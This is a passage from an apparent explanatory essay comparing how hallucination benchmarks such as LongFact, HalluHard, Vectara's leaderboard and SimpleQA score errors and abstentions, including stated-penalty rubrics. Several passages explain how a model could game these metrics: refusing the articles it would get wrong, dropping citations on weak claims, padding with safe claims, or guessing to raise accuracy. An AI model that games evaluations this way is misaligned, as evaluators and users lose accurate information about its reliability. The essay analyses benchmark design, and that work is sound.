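LongFact, the set of prompts by Wei et al. (2024), comes with a score that accounts for length. Their checking method, SAFE, runs several web searches for each claim and determines whether the results support it. SAFE uses only the short extracts that the search engine returns. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that it can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is further down the page.

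The score, F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the text's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of facts that the evaluators think a reader wants. Here are two texts scored with *K* = 20.

| | Long text | Short text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 20 | 5 |
| False claims | 4 | 1 |
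| Share of claims that are false | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 16/20 = 0.80 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| F1@20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Contains a hallucination | Yes | Yes |

The two texts have the same false share, but the long one scores far higher on F1@20. This gap depends entirely on *K*. With *K* = 4, both texts have full recall and score 0.89.

As long as a text has no more than *K* supported claims, F1@*K* equals twice the number of supported claims divided by the sum of *K* and the total number of claims. As with SimpleQA's F-score, a guess therefore raises the score on average if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the short text, that threshold is 16%. If the model adds 15 claims to that text and 4 of them are true, its F1@20 rises from 0.32 to 0.40, while the share of false claims rises from 20% to 60%.

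F1@*K* also gives a complete refusal a score of zero, the same as a text in which every claim is false. It measures how much true material the reader gets, so it penalises omission, but it can't replace the share of false claims as a measure of hallucination.

### Claims or whole texts?

Some evaluators instead report the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. By that measure both texts in the table fail, although one has four errors and the other has one.

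The same model can have a low error rate per claim and a much higher one per answer. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for GPT-5 on LongFact without web browsing, taken from the system card, the safety and performance report OpenAI published with the model in 2025. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, 18% of texts with 20 claims contain at least one error, and so do 39% of texts with 50 claims. Errors probably cluster in texts about obscure subjects, which would make the true shares lower.

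Length affects the share of false statements and the response-level rate in opposite ways. If a model adds 20 safe, obvious statements to a text with one false statement out of five, the false share falls from 20% to 4%, but the error remains. This padding doesn't lower the response-level rate, but a model can lower that rate by writing as little as possible.

### HalluHard

By 2026, the LongFact prompts had become too easy to separate leading models. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 starting questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, with another language model writing follow-up questions based on the tested model's answers. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge that can open full web pages and PDFs then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports what the model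 attributes to it. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails.

The second check catches errors that a reader would easily miss. In one example, a response cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but says its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA's annotators had to write questions whose answers would not change.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of "extracted and verifiable claims", so a good deal depends on what the judge extracts and what it treats as verifiable. The prompts that Fan and colleagues print for the legal questions contain these rules:

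| What the response contains | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| A claim without a citation | Not extracted |
| A hedge or other expression of uncertainty | Not extracted |
| A statement that the model would need to check the source | Abstention, not a hallucination |
| A citation that matches no source the judge can find | Hallucination |
| A citation whose page won't load | Not a hallucination |
| A real source that supports only part of the claim | Hallucination |

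The extractor is prompted to skip expressions of doubt, but the judge also has a rule for any abstention that is extracted anyway. Fan and colleagues don't explain whether such abstentions stay in the denominator. If a response yields five claims, of which two are hallucinated and one is an abstention, its hallucination rate is 40% if the abstention is counted and 50% if it isn't.

The first rule leaves a bigger gap, because a model can avoid having its weakest claims checked by dropping the citation whenever it is unsure. A model that follows the instruction to cite everything has all its claims open to checking. The rule for pages that won't load is also hard to apply, because an invented web address won't load either, and the judge has to work out whether the page is blocked or never existed.

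Because a model can improve its claim-level rate by writing fewer claims, Fan and colleagues draw five claims at random from each response to keep the comparison fair. This stops long responses from dominating the total, but it doesn't reveal omissions. If a model leaves out all its low-confidence claims, the five sampled claims will all be ones it was more confident about.

The number of claims gives a rough hint of how much a model left out. On the legal questions, each model could supply at most 1,500 claims. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied 1,184 at low reasoning effort and 1,454 at high effort. Its hallucination rate hardly changed (from 46.2% to 44.8%), so high effort produced about 100 more hallucinated claims and about 170 more sound ones. The missing claims at low effort could be abstentions, shorter answers or statements without citations, and the counts don't distinguish between these.

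#### Results

The table shows the two models with the lowest average rates, with and without web search.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
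| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |

Even the best system had a rate of about 30%. All the tested models were released between August and December 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The average combines a per-response rate for programming with per-claim rates for the other three columns. For programming, the judge reads the whole response and counts it as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, installation command or function. Over the other three columns alone, Claude with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 with search 45.7%, a gap of 15 points, compared with 8 in the full average.

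Search mostly helped the models cite sources that exist. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had content that the cited source didn't support. Some of these failures come from strict marking, because the judge fails a claim unless every part of it is fully supported. The judge's decisions about content matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time.

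Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, such as which gallery represents an artwork, about subjects that were either real but obscure or invented. Models abstained far more often on these than in the long conversations. They were also more likely to abstain on an invented artwork or paper than on an obscure real one. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure work for a model to try a guess. A model's abstention rate on short questions is therefore weak evidence about what it will do in a long answer, where it can leave out what it doesn't know.

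### Vectara's leaderboard

The original document contains all the evidence the judge needs to check a summary. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, runs a public leaderboard for summarization. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them technical or otherwise complex. The prompt instructs the model to use only information in the article and to keep the summary within 20% of the article's length.

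A classifier called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is therefore the share of summaries, not of claims, that are counted as hallucinations. A summary can also fail by adding something true. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes 750 summaries in which annotators used the label "benign" for additions that world knowledge supports but the article doesn't contain. In 84 of the summaries, a benign addition was the most serious problem that most annotators found. The set used articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so ordinary summaries may contain fewer such additions.

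#### Refusals

The leaderboard's prompt includes a fixed sentence for refusals: "I am unable to summarize this text." The model should use it only if the content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. If the model follows this instruction, a program can recognise refusals without a judge model, which makes the sentence similar to the special rejection symbol in Chow's theory.

Vectara publishes an answer rate and a hallucination rate for each model. The answer rate is the share of articles that the model properly summarised, and the hallucination rate covers only those articles. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing the articles it would have got wrong. Vectara gives this as the reason for publishing the answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

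Under a 95% threshold, a model can still lower its measured rate by refusing up to 5% of the articles and qualify for the chart. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles. If it refuses 50 difficult ones, including 40 of those 100, it has 60 hallucinations in 950 summaries, and its rate falls from 10% to 6.3%. That is a large change on a leaderboard whose best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%.

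The previous version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* prevented this more thoroughly. According to the project's repository as of August 2025, Vectara gave every model the same 1,000 short documents but calculated the rates only on the 831 that all of them had summarised. It also filtered out one-word and two-word answers. Tamber and colleagues, describing the same leaderboard, put the limit for a refusal at five words.

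When all models are scored on the same set of documents, no model can gain an advantage by choosing which ones to summarise. This mattered a lot on the old leaderboard because the rates were so low. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1%, or about 9 of the 831 summaries, and an answer rate of 89.5%, so it failed to summarise about 105 of the 1,000 documents. If its rate had covered only the documents it chose to summarise, refusing a handful of those it would have hallucinated on could have halved the rate.

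With a shared set, one model's refusals remove documents for every model. If the 169 removed documents were harder than average, every published rate was too low. Adding a model that refused other documents would shrink the set further and could change the scores of models Vectara had already tested. Vectara blamed the rejections on content filters that reacted to trigger words in harmless articles. The old answer rate therefore measured policy refusals at least as much as any caution about the text.

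#### What a summary leaves out

A summary has to leave out most of the article, so a model can drop a doubtful detail without anyone noticing. Neither version of Vectara's leaderboard measures whether the summary includes the important points. Vectara acknowledges that a program copying sentences from the article would have no hallucinations, and recommends using the hallucination rate alongside a separate test of summary quality.

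Both versions list the average length of each model's summaries, so readers could spot a model that wrote almost nothing. But shorter summaries weren't reliably freer of hallucinations. In August 2025, Google's Flan-T5-large wrote the shortest summaries, averaging about 21 words, and hallucinated in 18.3% of them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words and hallucinated in 0.7%.

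## How do the instructions given to the model change its abstentions?

SimpleQA's standard prompt contains only the question, so the model gets no indication of whether to guess. AA-Omniscience adds an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If a model abstains more on one benchmark than the other, the difference in prompts may be the reason.

Comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much the instruction matters, because their questions and judges differ too. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA questions, but its "Thinking" version abstained on at most a quarter of AA-Omniscience questions, even though the instructions there invited it to admit ignorance. To isolate the instruction's effect, evaluators have to keep the model, questions and judge the same and change only the prompt.

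An abstention count, and any rate that depends on it, reflects the prompt as well as the model. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to always make a best guess. The instruction reduced the share of questions the model didn't answer from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and incorrect answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. As a share of non-correct responses, incorrect answers therefore rose from about 25% to 98%.

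The instruction also changed which model looked more accurate. With the bare question, o4-mini was ahead of GPT-5-mini, at 20.6%. With the instruction, its accuracy hardly changed (20.2%) because it had few abstentions to convert into guesses, and GPT-5-mini overtook it.

When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it could answer only about 9% of the questions it had declined, so most of its abstentions were reasonable. The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. On the same assumption, it could answer about a quarter of the questions it had declined, so testing without the instruction missed more of what this model could answer.

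### 52% or 63%?

OpenAI published different SimpleQA figures for apparently the same model in September 2025.

| | OpenAI, September 2025 | Kalai and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, abstained | 52% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, correct | 22% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, incorrect | 26% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini, abstained | 1% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, correct | 24% | 20.6% |
| o4-mini, incorrect | 75% | 76.8% |

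The earlier figures, for "gpt-5-thinking-mini", come from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. Kalai and colleagues cite the same card when they discuss GPT-5-mini, so the two names probably refer to one model. Their test used SimpleQA's standard prompt, GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the default settings of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenAI's post doesn't give the prompt, the judge or the reasoning setting, so any of these could explain the difference. Both models were less accurate and abstained more in the later test, which suggests that something in the set-up changed for both.

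The 11 extra points of abstention replaced about 6 points of correct answers and 5 points of incorrect ones. The hallucination rate over attempts therefore barely changed, from 54% to 57%, much as if the model had withheld answers at random. But the rate over non-correct responses fell from 33% to 25%. A reader who compared the 33% with another company's 25% could mistake a difference in set-up for a difference between models.

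### When does a guess pay?

Whether a model should guess depends on what an error costs. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*. The break-even confidence, *t*, is therefore

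*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty for an error, *L* | Break-even confidence, *t* | Right answers needed to offset one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 |

A model with 60% confidence in a date gains an average of 0.2 points by answering when *L* is 1, but loses an average of 0.6 when *L* is 3. Setting *L* to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives the net score.

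The same incentive can take other forms. Kalai and colleagues give partial credit for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, it makes sense for a model to answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead makes both the reward and the penalty depend on the threshold.

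| Scoring at a threshold of 75% | Correct | Abstention | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reward and penalty both set by the threshold | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Models rank the same on all three scales because each scale is a rescaled version of the others. But the gaps between models differ, so readers need to know the scale to judge whether a lead is large. Moon reports one comparison at a 90% threshold as a difference of 0.063 on the first scale and 0.006 on the second.

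### Stating the penalty in the question

A benchmark can apply a penalty without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues call this a closed rubric and instead propose an open rubric, which puts the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, at a threshold of 75%, they add a note after the question saying that the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. The note gives the threshold so the model doesn't have to derive it.

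An open rubric tells the model how errors will be penalized. The argument for it is that a model given a closed rubric has to guess the penalty. Students answer differently when an exam deducts marks for wrong answers, and guessing isn't dishonest when it doesn't. With an open rubric, a low accuracy score can't be the result of caution that the evaluator didn't want.

#### The consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The method is a simple consistency check:

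1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads the question and both answers, and decides whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

A model that has learned a date well will usually produce it both times, while invented dates tend to vary. The check can't catch an error that the model repeats, and it discards a right answer if the other attempt was wrong. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

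Each table cell shows the result without the check, then with it. Each share of incorrect answers is the accuracy minus the published net score.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | Incorrect, scoring unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
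| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the models were not told how answers would be scored, the check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer aiming for a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the models were told the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

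The result at zero needs careful interpretation because Kalai and colleagues changed the method there. They told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of checking them for consistency. That can raise accuracy, but it doesn't reduce hallucination in the way the original check does. The experiment shows that a system can abstain when errors are penalized and guess when they aren't, as long as it is told which case applies.

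The check can also improve a model's score under an error penalty when the model isn't told how it will be scored. In that condition, with one point subtracted for each error, the check raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28 and Gemini's from 43 to 52.

Stating the penalty helped on its own, however. Without the consistency check, announcing a penalty of 1 raised the net score from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 7 to 14 for Claude and from 43 to 46 for Gemini. For Grok 4, announcing the penalty helped about as much as the consistency check did.

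#### Higher penalties

Kalai and colleagues also stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers in the instructions. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

A negative score means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one at *L* = 3, or fewer than nine at *L* = 9. The prompt had specified when to abstain, so the models either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't apply the threshold, and the score alone doesn't show which.

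### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Two other tests from 2026 looked at this more closely, and both found that models respond poorly to the size of the penalty.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt gave the scoring rule but not the break-even threshold, and asked for an answer with a confidence level.

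Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, although the threshold for answering was at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time.

The prompt also asked the models to "provide your best answer", which could have discouraged abstention. But Wang and colleagues tried a second version that told the models to abstain when their confidence was too low, and the results hardly changed.

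They then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to the stated confidences themselves. This improved all ten scores on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, after division by 1 + *L* to make different penalties comparable. All ten scores were still negative because the models were overconfident as well as unresponsive, and a correct decision rule can't help much when a model states 90% confidence in answers that are usually wrong.

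These results don't directly contradict the *Nature* experiment, in which models abstained more at higher thresholds. The two tests used different questions and wording, and no model was tested in both at a penalty above zero.

#### The wording matters more than the number

Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on small open models, using 500 trivia questions. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained.

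| Model | Question only | Rule, *t* = 50% | Rule, *t* = 90% | Reply line only | Reply line and rule, *t* = 50% | Reply line and rule, *t* = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| Average of the 12 main versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |

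(The 12 main versions are four models, including OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, at three stages of training each.)

A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often at 90% as at 50%. On average, the main versions abstained slightly less at 90%. The reply line had a much larger effect, even without any rule. An abstention rate of 93% left little room for a further rise, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and their rates still changed by only about 3 points.

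Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a fixed threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced average abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention but gave no threshold raised the rate to 55%, from 4% with the bare question. That line is probably the closest of Moon's prompts to AA-Omniscience's instruction. Small open models may be unusually sensitive to instructions, but an instruction of this kind could clearly account for a large difference between benchmarks.

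Part of the problem is that models don't always estimate accurately how likely they are to be right. To remove that difficulty, Moon showed the models one of their own answers with its probability of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The main versions still barely responded to the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better on this test, yet their decisions about ordinary questions hardly changed with the threshold. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt evidently won't necessarily do so when it has to supply one of them.

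Training a model to follow confidence thresholds didn't reliably work either. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%. At 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it should have answered more, but it answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered about 1%, which rose to at least 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

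On questions from *SimpleQA Verified*, the four fully trained models all had negative scores at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which matches one result from the *Nature* experiment. Unlike the larger models, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold.

#### Finding the threshold a model actually uses

A model can ignore the stated threshold and still abstain mainly when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies this by offering abstention as an extra option on 1,000 questions and advising the model to choose it if no answer is clearly correct. It then estimates the model's implicit threshold by fitting the probability of abstaining to the model's confidence and the question's difficulty.

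Benchmarks could usefully publish how much a model's implicit confidence threshold for answering changes when the instructions are reworded. A model with a steady threshold of 40% would answer too readily for use in a hospital, but its developer could correct for that. Correction is much harder if the threshold changes with every rewording.

Evaluators can also decide for the model when it should abstain. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert its response into a realistic probability, and kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a 50% threshold to 4% at a 90% threshold. The conversion doesn't always transfer between datasets. When it was calibrated on one trivia dataset and applied to another, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than always abstaining would have.

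### Which benchmarks reward abstention?

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know". WildBench uses judge models to rate responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A plausible fabrication could therefore score higher than an honest abstention.

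Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that this error can't replace a hallucination rate, because a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey is small and covers only the most prominent tests. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of others, some of which accept "I don't know". But developers and journalists pay most attention to the prominent tests, so OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests isn't enough and that the main benchmarks need new scoring.

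The prompt in AA-Omniscience, which launched after the survey, ranks an error below an abstention but doesn't state the size of the penalty. Any penalty above zero would fit that ranking, so the net score's 50% confidence threshold can't be inferred from the prompt. Stating the threshold would take one more sentence and would make it clearer whether a poor net score came from bad judgement or from a different assumption about the penalty.

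Wang and colleagues in effect built open-rubric versions of three existing benchmarks, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* puts a requested threshold in each prompt and requires models to abstain with exactly "IDK", so a program can recognise abstentions without a judge. It counts empty and truncated responses as errors, so a model can't get credit for abstaining by running out of tokens.

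### Objections to open rubrics

Someone who asks a model when an album went Gold doesn't attach a scoring rule, so a test that includes one may not predict the answer that person will get. Kalai and colleagues accept this as an advantage of closed rubrics. They add that a closed rubric with suitable hidden penalties could test whether a model can identify how serious an error would be without being told. But someone has to decide how serious each error is, and a model whose assessment differs will lose points.

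Running both kinds of test seems best. Asking the question alone shows roughly how a model behaves by default, and stating penalties shows whether a company that uses the model can change that behaviour with an instruction.

Following a rubric is also a separate skill from knowing facts or recognising ignorance, and Moon's results make this objection hard to dismiss. A benchmark that states only one penalty could reward a model that abstains whenever the prompt contains the word "abstain". Evaluators can guard against this by testing several thresholds and several wordings. Abstention should never fall as the threshold rises, and a model should never decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. Moon found that one version of a model made such reversals on up to 40% of questions.

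Open rubrics do nothing about hedged answers, because the judge still has only three labels.

It is also unclear how much developers would change their training if leaderboards adopted stated penalties. The experiment shows that a consistency check would earn a better score, but it does not show that any company trains its models to guess because of accuracy scores.

Three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* article work or have worked at OpenAI, and its argument is convenient for developers because it attributes hallucination partly to benchmarks. Independent tests would therefore be useful, though the break-even formula is simple arithmetic and the code for the experiment is public. The results don't especially favor OpenAI. Google's model scored highest in every column of the published comparison, and OpenAI's o4-mini was the example of a model that guesses too much.
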